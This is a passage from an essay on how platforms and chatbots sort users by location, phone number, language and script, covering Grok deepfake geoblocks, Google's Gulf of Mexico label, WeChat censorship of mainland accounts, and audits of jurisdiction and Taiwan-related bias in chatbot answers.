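A geoblock "where it's illegal" also depends on who decides what is illegal, and X decides first. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June 2026 that X had broken federal privacy law. BetaKit's *Elon Musk's X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that he asked xAI to suspend its image generator until it could show that the safeguards worked. The company refused, and he had no power to compel it. X also disputed his conclusions, according to Mondaq's *A Grok And A Hard Place*. In November the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued over the images, according to Barmann's *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (2026). Even when a location rule is supposed to follow local law, it can therefore follow the company's lawyers' reading of that law, at least until a court rules.

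### Travellers, VPN users and people in the photographs

Suppose a man in Manchester asks Grok to undress a photograph of a colleague, and Grok refuses. He then goes on holiday to a country with no law against such images, connects to the hotel's wifi and tries again. If the geoblock works as X described it, Grok now treats him as a local and may comply. Most rules should follow the user's location, just as a visitor should drive on the local side of the road, but here the colleague whom the rule protects is still at home.

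He could also stay at home and use a VPN. Law Society Gazette's *X's Grok restrictions 'a smokescreen'* (2026) reports that Rachel Morrogh, chief executive of the Dublin Rape Crisis Centre, said users could easily sidestep the restrictions this way. Film studios tolerate some evasion of their geoblocks because a viewer who gets round one costs them a little money. But the people with the strongest motive to get round Grok's block are the ones the law is aimed at.

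Morrogh's other objection is that people in countries without a block can presumably still alter images of people in countries where doing so is illegal. This objection is more damaging because locating users more accurately would not solve the problem. The geoblock applies according to where the user is, but the law exists largely to protect the person in the image, who may never have used Grok. If a man in a country without a block uses Grok to undress a photograph of a woman in Dublin, the geoblock does not protect her, even if it identifies his location correctly.

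British law deals with part of this. Ofcom says the Online Safety Act protects people in the UK from content that is illegal there, and does not require platforms to restrict what people in other countries can see. That is a reasonable limit on a national regulator, but it means a platform may have to hide the picture from the colleague's neighbours in Manchester while the man's friends abroad can still share it.

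On 26 March 2026 the District Court of Amsterdam ordered X and xAI to stop generating and distributing sexual deepfakes of people residing in the Netherlands (Golunova, 2026, *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes*). *Dutch court orders X Grok to stop AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Tech Policy Press) notes an exception for people who have given explicit consent. The ban depends on where the person in the picture lives, but news reports were less clear about this. For example, *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) describes an order against undressing people without their consent "in the Netherlands", which could equally mean that the user has to be there.

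Offlimits (2026), the Dutch centre for online abuse that brought and won the case, interprets the ruling as a worldwide ban. It argues that Grok doesn't check where the people in photographs live, so it can comply only by refusing such edits to everyone. It's hard to see another way to comply. To protect only Dutch residents, the company would have to identify the people in each photograph and find out where they live, presumably with face recognition, which would itself intrude on their privacy. The penalty for not complying is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million.

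On the all-subjected principle, Brazilians can fairly object to a Dutch judge deciding what they may do with an image generator, since they have no vote in the Netherlands. But the order binds the company and protects only residents of the Netherlands. A user in Brazil loses the ability to undress strangers in images without their consent, which he had no good claim to. Because the refusal is blanket, he may also lose some harmless pictures, such as a politician in swimming trunks. That loss seems small compared with leaving the protection of a woman in the Netherlands to the law of wherever the user is.

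The EU, meanwhile, has legislated by location. Since 2 December 2026, developers may not place such "nudification" systems on the market or put them into service in the EU, and nobody may use them there, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni, după scandalul „deepfake”-urilor generate de Grok*. But a user in Belgrade who alters a photograph of a woman in Zagreb is outside the EU. If the function is unavailable inside the EU, the developer may well have complied with the law even though he can still alter her photograph.

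### Three labels for one gulf

Map names are a fairer test of location as a unit because they don't expose a third person in this way. On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the US government to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America. Google said that Google Maps takes such changes from official sources and shows people the name their own country uses. After the federal database of place names changed, users in the United States saw "Gulf of America" and users in Mexico saw "Gulf of Mexico". Everyone else saw the Mexican name with the American one in brackets.

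Trump's order covered the part of the gulf over the American continental shelf, up to the maritime boundaries with Mexico and Cuba. Google put the new label on the whole gulf. Mexico's president, Claudia Sheinbaum, objected that the United States could not rename Mexican waters, and in May 2025 she said Mexico had sued Google.

An elected president authorised the American name, but only for the federal government's use. American law did not require private maps to adopt it, so Google itself extended the name to its American users, many of whom thought it silly. Google's unit of localization also leaves out Cubans, who live on the gulf and have a government with its own view, but see both names, as people in Finland do.

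Google defers to governments so that it doesn't have to rule on every disputed name, which is a sensible aim for a company that publishes maps everywhere. But it already had a neutral label with both names, and it withheld that label from Americans and Mexicans, who had the most reason to know that the other country disagreed. A Mexican tourist who lands in Houston may see a different name for the gulf than she saw at home, or the same name if the map uses her phone's settings instead of its connection. Either way, she doesn't learn why. A chatbot that followed Google's policy would have the same effect, and people would be less likely to notice because they rarely compare their answers across a border.

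### Censorship by phone number on WeChat

WeChat combines a messenger, a payment service and a browser, and most of its more than a billion users are in China. Although it isn't primarily a chatbot, any AI company that asks for a phone number at sign-up gets the same information about its users. Buying a SIM card in mainland China requires identification, so a mainland number is fairly good evidence of a user's recorded identity at sign-up.

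The best evidence about its use comes from the Citizen Lab, a group at the University of Toronto that studies surveillance and censorship. WeChat's filter ran on Tencent's servers, where outside researchers couldn't inspect it. For *One App, Two Systems* (2016), Lotus Ruan, Jeffrey Knockel and colleagues therefore sent messages between accounts they controlled and checked which ones arrived. The messages contained keywords that earlier research had found on the blocklists of other Chinese apps. They compared accounts opened using mainland Chinese phone numbers with those opened elsewhere, and linked a mainland account to a foreign number to see whether the censorship would lift.

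WeChat's keyword filter applied only to accounts opened with mainland Chinese phone numbers, and it still applied if the user later switched to a non-mainland number or moved abroad. WeChat did not notify the sender or the recipient when it blocked a message. More keywords triggered the filter in group chats, which reach more people, than in one-to-one chats. WeChat's built-in browser also blocked mainland accounts from opening news sites critical of China that other accounts could open.

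For *Censored Contagion* (2020), Citizen Lab researchers tested censorship on WeChat during the first weeks of the coronavirus outbreak. They set up a group chat of three accounts, one with a mainland number and two with Canadian numbers, and posted text from Chinese-language news articles from a Canadian account. When a text failed to reach the mainland account, they cut it down until they had isolated the words responsible. Between 1 January and 15 February, they found 516 blocked word combinations about the outbreak, including some critical of the government and some about Li Wenliang, the doctor who had warned colleagues about the virus. The filter also affects people who write to mainland accounts, so if a woman in Toronto who has never been to China writes to a relative with such an account, some of her messages are not delivered.

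In *We Chat, They Watch* (2020), Knockel and colleagues sent politically sensitive files between accounts registered outside China, and the files arrived. When they later sent a file with the same digital fingerprint to a mainland account, WeChat blocked it at once. Tencent must have analysed the foreign users' files and added them to what it censors for mainland users. The company replied that content shared among international users is private.

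It's unclear how much of this still holds in 2026. Tencent runs what it describes as two services, Weixin for mainland numbers and WeChat for others, each with its own terms. The Citizen Lab's 2023 and 2024 studies dealt with data collection and encryption, so they don't show what happens now when a Weixin user links a foreign number. The number presumably still determines which censorship applies to an account, but the evidence that the censorship survives a change of number is ten years old. Chinese law also doesn't obviously require chatbot developers to tie censorship to the account, since the 2023 rules on generative AI apply based on location, to services offered to the public in mainland China.

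Accounts opened with a mainland number are a poor proxy for the Chinese people. They include that of a Korean engineer who bought a SIM card in Shenzhen for a two-year job and has since gone home. They also include those of emigrants who have become Canadians, even though Chinese law withdraws nationality from people who settle abroad and take another. The category misses Chinese citizens who first signed up with a Vancouver number, and nearly everyone in Hong Kong, which has its own dialling code. The officials whose instructions Tencent carries out don't answer to any of these people, or to residents of Shenzhen, in a free election.

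### Emigrants and stakeholder citizenship

A *diaspora* consists of people who live outside a homeland to which they keep ties of membership, language or identity. Roughly eleven million people born in Mexico live in the United States, and Mexican citizens among them have been able to vote in Mexican presidential elections from abroad since 2006. A Mexican citizen in Chicago may therefore have helped elect the president who sued Google over its name for the Gulf of Mexico. But because Google picks the name by location, her map shows the official American one. Unless she has also become an American citizen, she couldn't vote in the election of the president who chose it.

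A woman who left Chengdu for Vancouver has the opposite problem. Her new neighbours can discuss Chinese politics freely on WeChat, but she can't, because she opened her account at nineteen with a Chinese number. She could open another account, but her parents, her classmates and the family group are all connected to the old one, and she can't easily move them to a different app because China blocks most foreign messengers. She did accept Tencent's terms, but she did so in Chengdu, where every messenger was filtered, so her acceptance is not much of an agreement to be filtered in Canada.

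Account rules can also help emigrants. An account that kept its country setting would let the woman in Chicago keep the Mexican name, and would spare travellers sudden changes at the border. The WeChat rule is a problem because the user can't remove it and never had a say in it.

The political theorist Rainer Bauböck has tried to specify which emigrants should have a say. Under the stakeholder principle in his "Stakeholder Citizenship and Transnational Political Participation" (2007), people have a claim to belong to a political community if their autonomy and well-being are linked to its future. This covers fewer people than a rule that includes everyone affected by the community's decisions. A Brazilian soybean farmer may lose money when China changes its tariffs, but his life doesn't depend on how China governs itself in the way a citizen's does. The principle also covers people who no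 longer live under the community's laws, since an emigrant can keep her stake after she leaves. In a 2009 article, Bauböck says a person qualifies if she depends on the community for the long-term protection of her basic rights or has lived under its authority for a significant part of her life.

Both women qualify, since they grew up in the countries they left. They may also be stakeholders where they live now, and Bauböck accepts that someone can have a claim in two places. The Korean engineer probably isn't a stakeholder in China after two years. The claim weakens over generations, so the Chicago woman's grandchildren would have little ground for a Mexican vote if they have never lived in Mexico.

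Claudio López-Guerra took a stricter view in "Should Expatriates Vote?" (2005), applying the all-subjected principle to argue that people who have left for good should lose the vote. An emigrant in Chicago can vote for a candidate who will raise taxes or cut hospitals in Puebla, though she will neither pay those taxes nor need those hospitals. Bauböck can answer that many emigrants return or have parents who use those hospitals, and that citizenship is meant to last a lifetime and shouldn't lapse and revive whenever someone moves. This defends her citizenship well but is less convincing as a defence of her vote on next year's budget, especially if her country has so many emigrants that they could decide a close election.

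López-Guerra's argument works differently for the woman in Vancouver, because a mainland rule still applies to her whenever she writes to her mother. On his principle, that gives her a claim either to help make the rule or to be free of it. Only the Chinese state could give her a real say, and it doesn't give one to people in Chengdu. But Tencent could release her account from the rule if the authorities allowed it.

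Neither IP addresses nor phone numbers were designed to identify stakeholders. A mainland Chinese number is a little more useful for this than an IP address because it suggests that its owner once lived in China, but it doesn't show whether she grew up there or worked there on a two-year contract. A company that wanted to respect an emigrant's ties would do better to ask her about them. Google could let the woman in Chicago choose which country's place names she sees without changing anyone else's map. Grok's developer can't let users decide in the same way whether to undress people in photographs, because that harms the person in the picture.

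## Prompt language taken for jurisdiction in seven chatbots

Google and X chose to sort their users by location, and Tencent chose to sort them by phone number. Chatbot users can also be sorted by language, even if nobody chose to do so. When someone asks a chatbot about public rules without saying where she lives, it can describe one country's law, compare several countries' laws, or answer in general terms. Wang and Suresh's audit, mentioned earlier in the example of the woman in Berlin, tested whether a prompt's language affects which *jurisdiction* the answer assumes, meaning the territory or set of people to which a governing body's law applies.

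### How the audit worked

Wang and Suresh wrote 60 short prompts about matters such as income tax, patients' rights and food inspection. The prompts are phrases like those a person might type into a search box, and none mentions a country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher wrote each one in English and Chinese.

Four of the seven models came from American developers (GPT-5.4, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama 3.1 8B) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek-Chat, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B). The researchers gave each model every prompt under three conditions: with no system prompt, with an instruction to be a helpful assistant and answer directly and concisely, and with the instruction "Give only one answer: state your single best response." This produced 2,520 answers.

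A bilingual annotator read every answer without knowing which model had written it, and recorded whose rules it mainly described. For one prompt, "Unemployment insurance and its coverage", the annotator would label an answer US if it described state agencies paying benefits under a federal framework, usually for up to 26 weeks. The answer wouldn't have to name the country, because the institutions identify it. An answer about contributions under China's Social Insurance Law would be labeled China, and one about Germany's Federal Employment Agency would be labeled Other. An answer that described American and German rules side by side would be labeled Multiple, and one that mentioned only that workers usually need a record of contributions would be labeled Generic. Refusals and off-topic answers were labeled None.

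Answers that asked which country the user meant had no separate label, so the published figures don't show how often the chatbots asked.

### Which country the chatbots assumed

The table gives the percentage of answers that assumed the United States or China. Most of the remaining answers were Multiple or Generic.

| Models and prompt language | US, no added prompt | China, no added prompt | US, one answer forced | China, one answer forced |
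|---|---|---|---|---|
| American models, English | 29.2 | 0.4 | 69.6 | 0.8 |
| American models, Chinese | 0.8 | 42.9 | 0.0 | 58.8 |
| Chinese models, English | 16.1 | 7.8 | 81.1 | 0.6 |
| Chinese models, Chinese | 1.1 | 61.7 | 5.6 | 46.1 |

With no added prompt, the American models assumed China in 42.9% of their answers to Chinese prompts and 0.4% of their answers to English ones. The developer's nationality mattered less than one might expect. When forced to give one answer in English, the Chinese models assumed the United States more often than the American models did, because the American models chose a third country in about a fifth of cases.

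When forced to give one answer, the seven models together assumed the United States for 74.5% of English prompts and China for 53.3% of Chinese ones. Wang and Suresh interpret this condition as a test of which country a model defaults to when it must choose one. That interpretation works well for English, but in Chinese the instruction made the Chinese models less likely to settle on one country, and their share of single-country answers fell from about 63% to 53%. They seem to have treated the request for "one answer" as a request for one general statement.

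The effect had the same direction in all seven models under all three conditions, but its size is much less certain. For the American models with no added prompt, Chinese input raised the share of answers about China by 42.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 17 to 65.

One person labelled all the answers, but the labels didn't require fine judgement. A second coder relabelled 150 of them and agreed on 83.3%, so labelling errors probably don't explain gaps this large. The artificial prompts are a bigger limitation. A real user might mention her city or employer, or reply when the first answer looks wrong. Her app may also have other signals, whereas Wang and Suresh ran some models on their own machines and reached the others through the developers' programming interfaces. The ChatGPT app, for example, can also use the IP address, so it may make this mistake less often, at least when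 it searches the web. Wang and Suresh didn't measure whether people notice a wrong jurisdiction or act on it, and they tested only two languages, so their results don't show whether Arabic or Spanish has the same effect.

### A Chinese-speaking worker in Hamburg

A man from Wuhan who works in a Hamburg warehouse learns that his contract will not be renewed. He reads German slowly, so he asks a chatbot in Chinese about unemployment insurance, and he doesn't mention Germany because it seems obvious to him. If the American models in the audit are a guide, he has a good chance of getting an answer about China, a slightly better chance of getting a general one, and very little chance of getting one about Germany alone. With no added prompt, none of those models' 240 answers to Chinese prompts was solely about a country other than China or the United States.

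An answer about China might not seem wrong to him. It would probably list at least a year of contributions and involuntary job loss as conditions, and Germany also normally requires twelve months of contributions, within the last thirty. But it would omit that German benefit is about 60% of previous net pay, or more with a child. It would also omit that he must register as a job-seeker three months before his contract ends, or within three days of learning that it will end if less time remains. If he misses that deadline, he can lose a week of benefit.

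Some of the other prompts concern rights, such as "The right to form labor unions and bargain collectively". In China every union has to belong to a single official federation, while the German constitution lets workers found their own. If the man gets the Chinese answer, he may conclude that he and his colleagues can't found a union of their own, though they have a constitutional right to. He would then be basing his opinion of unions on the wrong country's law, even though the chatbot hasn't expressed an opinion itself.

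Whether people write in Chinese is a poor guide to whether they live under Chinese law. Localizing by language wrongly includes this emigrant in Hamburg, along with most Chinese speakers in Singapore and Malaysia. It misses an engineer in Shanghai who writes in English, and Tibetans and Uyghurs who write in their own languages. Nor did anyone authorise it. China's legislature never claimed to set unemployment benefits in Hamburg, whatever say an emigrant should keep in his homeland's politics. The German parliament, which did set them, had no part in the chatbot's choice, and quite possibly nobody at the company did either.

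### Words that occur together in training text

The first explanation Wang and Suresh discuss is the training data. A language model learns to predict the next words in a huge collection of text. If the Chinese term for unemployment insurance usually appears near mainland laws and offices, the model learns to follow the term with text about them. English terms such as "income tax" often appear near American agencies, but they also appear in text from Britain, India and Australia. This might explain why English prompts led to more mixed answers until the researchers forced a choice. Only about 8% of the training text for Meta's Llama 3 was in languages other than English, so English web pages influenced it heavily.

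The audit can't establish that this is the cause, because it compares finished products. Fine-tuning often relies on people's ratings of a model's answers, and if many of the raters are American, they may reward answers that assume American institutions. A provider's hidden instructions could also contribute. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on different collections. That would be expensive, and for the closed models it would require the developers' cooperation.

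The wording of the prompts may also contribute to the shift, and the published prompt list gives some evidence for this. The Chinese prompts use the simplified characters of mainland China, while Taiwan and Hong Kong use traditional ones. The prompt on administrative appeals uses *xingzheng fuyi*, the name of a procedure in mainland law that has a different name in Taiwan. The English prompts also point to one country, with American spellings such as "labor". A chatbot that answers about China may therefore be responding to a legal term as well as to the language. This weakens the claim that language alone causes the shift, but it doesn't help the man in Hamburg, who learned his legal vocabulary in Wuhan and would probably use the same words.

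Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, provide better evidence on the later stages of training. They wrote 44 questions whose answers vary by place, such as the emergency phone number or the legal drinking age, and put them to 32 models in 12 languages without naming a place. For some open models, they compared the version trained only to predict text with the version trained further to follow instructions. In every model family, the instruction-trained version gave the American answer to non-English questions more often. It also tended to give more answers per question, and the extra one was often American. Co-occurrence in the original text therefore can't fully explain the preference for American answers, though the further training may be bringing out a preference that the text had created.

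This seems to conflict with the audit, in which Chinese prompts hardly ever led to an American framework, because Mor-Lan and colleagues counted every answer that presented the American fact as correct, even next to the right local one. Asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, for example, one model listed those of South Korea, the United States and Japan. Wang and Suresh would have labelled that answer Multiple. An unneeded American phone code does little harm if the Korean one is there too. In 6.5% of responses, however, the American fact replaced the local one, as when a model answered a question in French about the signing of the constitution with the date for the US Constitution.

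### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

An English speaker outside the United States faces much the same problem as the man in Hamburg. Wang and Suresh cite a Canadian business magazine's report that accountants spent the 2026 tax season correcting AI advice that applied American tax rules to Canadians. Mor-Lan and colleagues found that, among English-speaking countries, the models favoured the United States and neglected Australia, New Zealand and South Africa. Across all the languages tested, the models tended to favour countries with more speakers, although population explained less than half of the variation.

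Naming the place solves only part of the problem. *Place Matters* (Curran, Sporne and colleagues, 2025) tested three leading models of late 2024 on 100 legal problems from Reddit, rewritten so that they could have happened anywhere and then each set in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. The models had to give an answer, the exact provision that supported it, and a summary of that provision. Two lawyers then looked up the law. The summaries were wrong in some respect in 45% of answers for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney, and seriously wrong in 24%, 37% and 46%. When asked about a defendant in Sydney who flees before his last court date, one model cited a section that it said dealt with arrest warrants, but the section is about offenders who challenge the parole authority's decisions.

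The simplest explanation is again the amount of training text. California has about 39 million people and New South Wales about 8 million, so there is presumably more writing online about Californian law. The Australian results fit this explanation. Errors appeared in 39% of the answers that cited the Fair Work Act, which applies nationwide, and in all 32 answers that cited the New South Wales tenancy act. But California also puts much of its law into a few large codes, which may make the right provision easier to find. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London. The Reddit forum is also largely American, so its users' problems may suit Californian law better even after the researchers removed the American terms.

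Newer models do much better on tests that name the jurisdiction. *CrossLex* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions about the law of China, California and Germany. In one, a 16-year-old buys an online membership, which a guardian may have to approve or the child may be able to cancel, depending on the place. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each chose the right conclusion at least 98% of the time. These scores probably overstate the models' ability, because *CrossLex* kept only questions on which three other AI models had agreed about both the answer and the sources. Even on these questions, DeepSeek's V4 Pro got 96% right for China and 73% for Germany. The three leading models were much worse at citing the right sources than at choosing the right answer. Still, if the man in Hamburg used one of them, the main obstacle might be that it didn't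 know he was in Germany.

### Asking for the country or stating it

Wang and Suresh recommend that a chatbot ask for the location when the rules depend on it and the user hasn't given it. If the chatbot has to answer first, it should briefly compare several jurisdictions or state at the beginning which one it assumes.

A chatbot can state its assumption in one short sentence, such as "This describes unemployment insurance in mainland China." The man in Hamburg would then know at once to ask again, and he would reveal nothing about himself unless he chose to. Leaving that sentence out seems hard to justify, although someone who skims the answer may still miss it.

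A model that answers by comparing several countries may mix them up, even though a comparison looks like the safest choice. In another task, Yang and colleagues gave the models a list of legal conclusions and asked which belonged to which jurisdiction. GPT-5.6 matched the whole set correctly in 43.7% of cases and Claude Opus 4.8 in 86.9%. The task's format may explain some of the difficulty, since both did well when they only had to choose the correct combination from a few options. Still, a comparison that presented China's deadline as Germany's would be worse for the man than an answer clearly labelled as applying to China.

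The remaining option is to ask the user, which chatbots don't seem to do much on their own initiative. According to *LUCid* (2026), a study of how assistants use what they know about a person, models without such information mostly assumed a Western setting instead of asking. Wang and Suresh worry that frequent questions would annoy people and burden newcomers who don't yet know the official vocabulary. The annoyance may be smaller than they fear. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 180 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or a smart lock, with the help of an assistant. The half whose assistant asked two questions before answering were more satisfied.

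They also checked less, spending an average of 55 seconds reading each response, against 81 seconds in the other group, and accepting 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, against 39%. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. None of the tasks involved law. But if the same happens with legal advice, the man in Hamburg could tell the chatbot that he works in Germany, get a wrong account of German law and trust it more because the chatbot had asked. A link to the employment agency's page would help him more than a second question.

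It would be better for the chatbot to ask this man where he pays his contributions than where he is. His location would usually be enough, but if his employer in Wuhan had only posted him to Hamburg for two years, he might still be in the Chinese insurance scheme under an agreement between the two countries, and the Chinese answer would then be right. For a worker in the United States, the chatbot would also need to know the state, because each state runs its own programme.

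How much privacy the user gives up depends on how precise the answer has to be. A company whose servers already receive an IP address learns little from being told "Germany", because it could guess the country without asking. Even a time zone, which DuckDuckGo passes on, would be enough. Hamburg shares its time zone with France and Poland but not with China, so the time zone would show that the guess from language was doubtful and that the chatbot should ask.

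A more precise location can be sensitive. In the United States, whether an abortion is legal depends on the state, and a woman who lives where it is banned may not want a record linking her question to her state. A chatbot that requires her location before answering could discourage her from asking. It could instead list the laws of several states and let her find her own. This risks mixing them up, so each law would need a link to an official source.

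## Chinese-language answers about Taiwan and other disputes

The man in Hamburg can get a better answer by saying he works in Germany, because a German law applies to him, but naming a place doesn't help someone who asks whether Taiwan is a country. Taiwan has an elected president and parliament, an army and its own currency, and the People's Republic of China has never governed it. But Beijing claims the island as Chinese territory, and only about a dozen states have formal relations with Taiwan's government, whose official name is the Republic of China. People on every side of this dispute write in Chinese, so if a chatbot's answer in Chinese follows one side's account, readers on the other sides get that account too.

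### Two scripts and several governments

Chinese has two written forms. In the 1950s and 1960s the government in Beijing replaced many characters with simpler ones, and people in mainland China now write this Simplified script. Chinese speakers in Singapore and Malaysia mostly write it too. In Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, people still write the older, Traditional script. Many characters have different computer codes in the two scripts, so software can usually identify the script from a single sentence.

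Script therefore sorts Chinese speakers more finely than language does, and it will usually separate a user in Taipei from one in Shanghai, but neither script group corresponds to a single people. The Traditional group combines about 23 million people in Taiwan, who elect their own government, with about eight million in Hong Kong and Macau, which belong to the People's Republic. The Simplified group includes Singaporeans and Malaysians who have no vote in either Taipei or Beijing. Sorting by script also puts some individuals in the wrong group. Hundreds of thousands of people from the mainland have married Taiwanese citizens, and after some years they can gain the right to vote in Taiwan. A woman who moved from Fuzhou to Taipei and still types in the Simplified characters she learned at school would count as a mainlander. A Taiwanese engineer in Shanghai would also count as one if his employer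 had set his computer to Simplified.

Even if software could identify Taiwan's citizens exactly, the dispute would remain. They meet Cheneval and Schimmelfennig's definition of a people because they have their own parties, elections and public debate. Beijing holds that all Chinese must decide Taiwan's future, which would make Taiwan's citizens a tiny minority of the electorate. The two governments disagree about who should vote, as nationalists and unionists do in Northern Ireland. The all-subjected principle favours Taipei, because Beijing's laws don't in practice bind people living in Taiwan.

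### What counts as a correct answer about Taiwan

In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026), a member of Taiwan's parliament, tested how chatbots describe Taiwan by putting ten questions to 17 models in English and in Traditional Chinese. Ten of the models were American, six Chinese and one French. The questions included "Is Taiwan a country?", "Who governs Taiwan?" and "What is the capital of Taiwan?" An answer passed only if it acknowledged the sovereignty and self-government of the Republic of China. It failed if it dodged the question or used one of Beijing's phrases, such as "province of China" or "sacred territory".

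GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 passed all ten questions in English and eight in Chinese. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed eight in English and six in Chinese, but the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed eight in English and all ten in Chinese. Two Chinese models, DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max, passed none in either language. For some questions, including whether Taiwan is a country, Qwen's service returned only an error message.

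A gap of two questions out of ten could easily be chance, and Ko's own statistical test found no reliable difference between the languages for any model. The reported scores also conflict. According to the abstract, 15 of the 17 models gave different results in the two languages, and DeepSeek Chat passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English. Ko takes this as a sign that Chinese developers train their models to spread propaganda among foreigners. In another set of scores, DeepSeek Chat passed one question in each language and at least eight models showed no gap. From these scores, Ko concludes that Chinese developers censor everyone alike. The benchmark is good evidence that several Chinese models repeat Beijing's position, but it can't show that they do so more in English.

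Ko's scoring rule would fail some accurate answers if it were applied strictly. "Taiwan governs itself under an elected president, and Beijing regards it as a province of China" is true, but its second half contains a banned phrase. Ko suggests that some larger models may have lost points this way by trying to describe both sides. In the Chinese answers that failed, Western models more often used phrases such as "From the perspective of the People's Republic of China". Ko calls this contamination from Chinese-language training data, though the phrase also makes clear whose view is being described.

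This benchmark measures how closely an answer follows the position of Taiwan's government. A Taiwanese ministry could reasonably use it to choose a chatbot for its website, but it is a poor measure of what a reader in Singapore should see. Ko sits in an elected parliament and so has more of a mandate than an AI company, but one member's benchmark does not carry parliament's authority, and Taiwan's main parties disagree about the island's relationship to China.

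Ko also points to a more mundane source of bias, the international standard for country codes, which lists the island as "Taiwan, Province of China". Airlines, hotels and shops copy the list into their own systems, and models learn from the resulting pages. If a website's country menu uses the same list, a Taiwanese user has to accept Beijing's description of her home to say where she lives.

Ko acknowledges that the Chinese questions were all in Traditional script. The benchmark therefore compares English with the script used in Taiwan and doesn't test Simplified, which most Chinese readers use. Ko expects that questions in Simplified would bring even Western models' answers closer to Beijing's position.

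### Whether the script changes the answer

Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt had already compared simplified and traditional Chinese in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (2025), to find out whether censorship inside China affects answers that people get elsewhere. They gave seven American models the same sentence in each script, "Tell me about" followed by a subject. Only the character codes differed, which avoids a weakness of Wang and Suresh's audit, where some Chinese legal terms already indicated the mainland.

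When asked about the Uyghurs in Simplified Chinese, ChatGPT described their music, festivals and farming, and mentioned "some tense relations" with the Han majority in recent years. It did not mention accusations of genocide. In Traditional Chinese, it accused the Chinese government of genocide and described camps in which Uyghurs had to give up their religion.

The full results are less dramatic than this example. The subjects included 582 keywords that Chinese platforms had censored and the names of 500 people whom the Chinese government had detained, along with 491 nonpolitical nouns for comparison. The researchers asked each question ten times. They trained a classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, to distinguish the censored mainland encyclopedia Baidu Baike from Chinese Wikipedia, which Beijing blocks. For four of the seven models, answers to Simplified prompts resembled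 Baidu Baike significantly more often than answers to Traditional prompts did. The other three, GPT-4o mini and two Claude models, showed no such difference. In another test, four models gave more opinionated answers in Traditional, though an opinionated answer need not be critical.

Refusals mostly showed the opposite pattern. The seven models refused 9,835 times in Traditional and 7,850 times in Simplified, and one model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, accounted for most of the gap. The largest group of refusals concerned sexual subjects. Ahmed and colleagues count a difference in either direction as possible evidence of what they call *censorship bias*, but censorship in Beijing does not easily explain more refusals in Taiwan's script. The evidence best supports a narrower claim, that some models' answers in Simplified read more like text that has passed a censor. These models date from 2024, and their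 developers have since replaced them.

The people most exposed to this effect live outside China, where American chatbots are available. The woman from Chengdu who moved to Vancouver can use ChatGPT there, and she would probably write to it in Simplified Chinese. She could get a milder account of Xinjiang than her neighbour from Taipei would, even though Canada censors neither of them and OpenAI has no duty to the Chinese government there.

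Script also affects answers that have nothing to do with sovereignty. *Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) gave 11 models definitions of 110 everyday things that have different names in Taiwan and on the mainland. A computer mouse, for example, is a *shubiao* in Shanghai and a *huashu* in Taipei. Every model except Breeze gave the right local word more often when the question was in Simplified characters, including Taiwan-LLM, a model trained for Taiwan. Breeze, another model for Traditional Chinese, did about equally well in both scripts. Every model was more likely to give the other side's word when the question was in Traditional.

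In a second task, the researchers listed ten popular mainland names and ten popular Taiwanese ones and asked the models to choose the employee whose name suggested the best qualifications. Declining would be the sensible response, and unbiased choices would be split evenly between the two groups. Most of the models favoured the Taiwanese names.

Lyu and colleagues partly explain the first result by a shortage of Taiwanese terms in the training text. They trace the second to preferences for particular characters and to differences in how models split the scripts into smaller units before processing them. Neither explanation involves an opinion about Taiwan. A developer who saw only the first result might decide that the model favoured the mainland and try to push it towards Taiwan, which could make the hiring bias worse.

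### Languages on opposite sides of a dispute

Greek and Turkish match the two sides of a dispute much better than the Chinese scripts do. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, asked nine models 24 political questions, and tested seven of the models in the languages of the countries concerned. For seven disputes between countries with different languages, they asked in both languages. The models changed sides between the languages in 36.7% of cases, which would be 18 of the 49 combinations of model and dispute. For instance, GPT-4o mini supported Greece's claims in the Aegean Sea when asked in Greek and Turkey's claims when asked in Turkish.

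The design probably exaggerates how often this happens in ordinary use. Many questions asked which side was "justified" and ended with the two names in brackets, which pushes a model to pick one. Some positions also changed within a single language. On Kashmir, which India and Pakistan both claim, rewording the English question got at least one contrary answer from eight of the nine models.

Language didn't affect the answers about every dispute. All seven models said Ukraine was justified in the war that Russia began in 2022, whether asked in Russian or Ukrainian. DeepSeek supported China's rule in Tibet however the researchers asked. Perhaps the language of a prompt matters most when a model's other training hasn't already settled the answer. That would explain why the answers about the Aegean changed with the language and those about Ukraine didn't, but with so few disputes it is only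 a guess.

The number of people killed in an air strike is a matter of fact, which leaves less room for disagreement than questions about justification do. In "How User Language Affects Conflict Fatality Estimates in ChatGPT" (2024), Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel asked GPT-3.5 how many people died in particular strikes, using Hebrew and Arabic for Israeli attacks and Turkish and Kurdish for Turkish ones. The model tended to give lower figures in the attacker's language. GPT-3.5 is very old now, and a current chatbot can search for the figure, but a search in Turkish may also find mostly Turkish reports.

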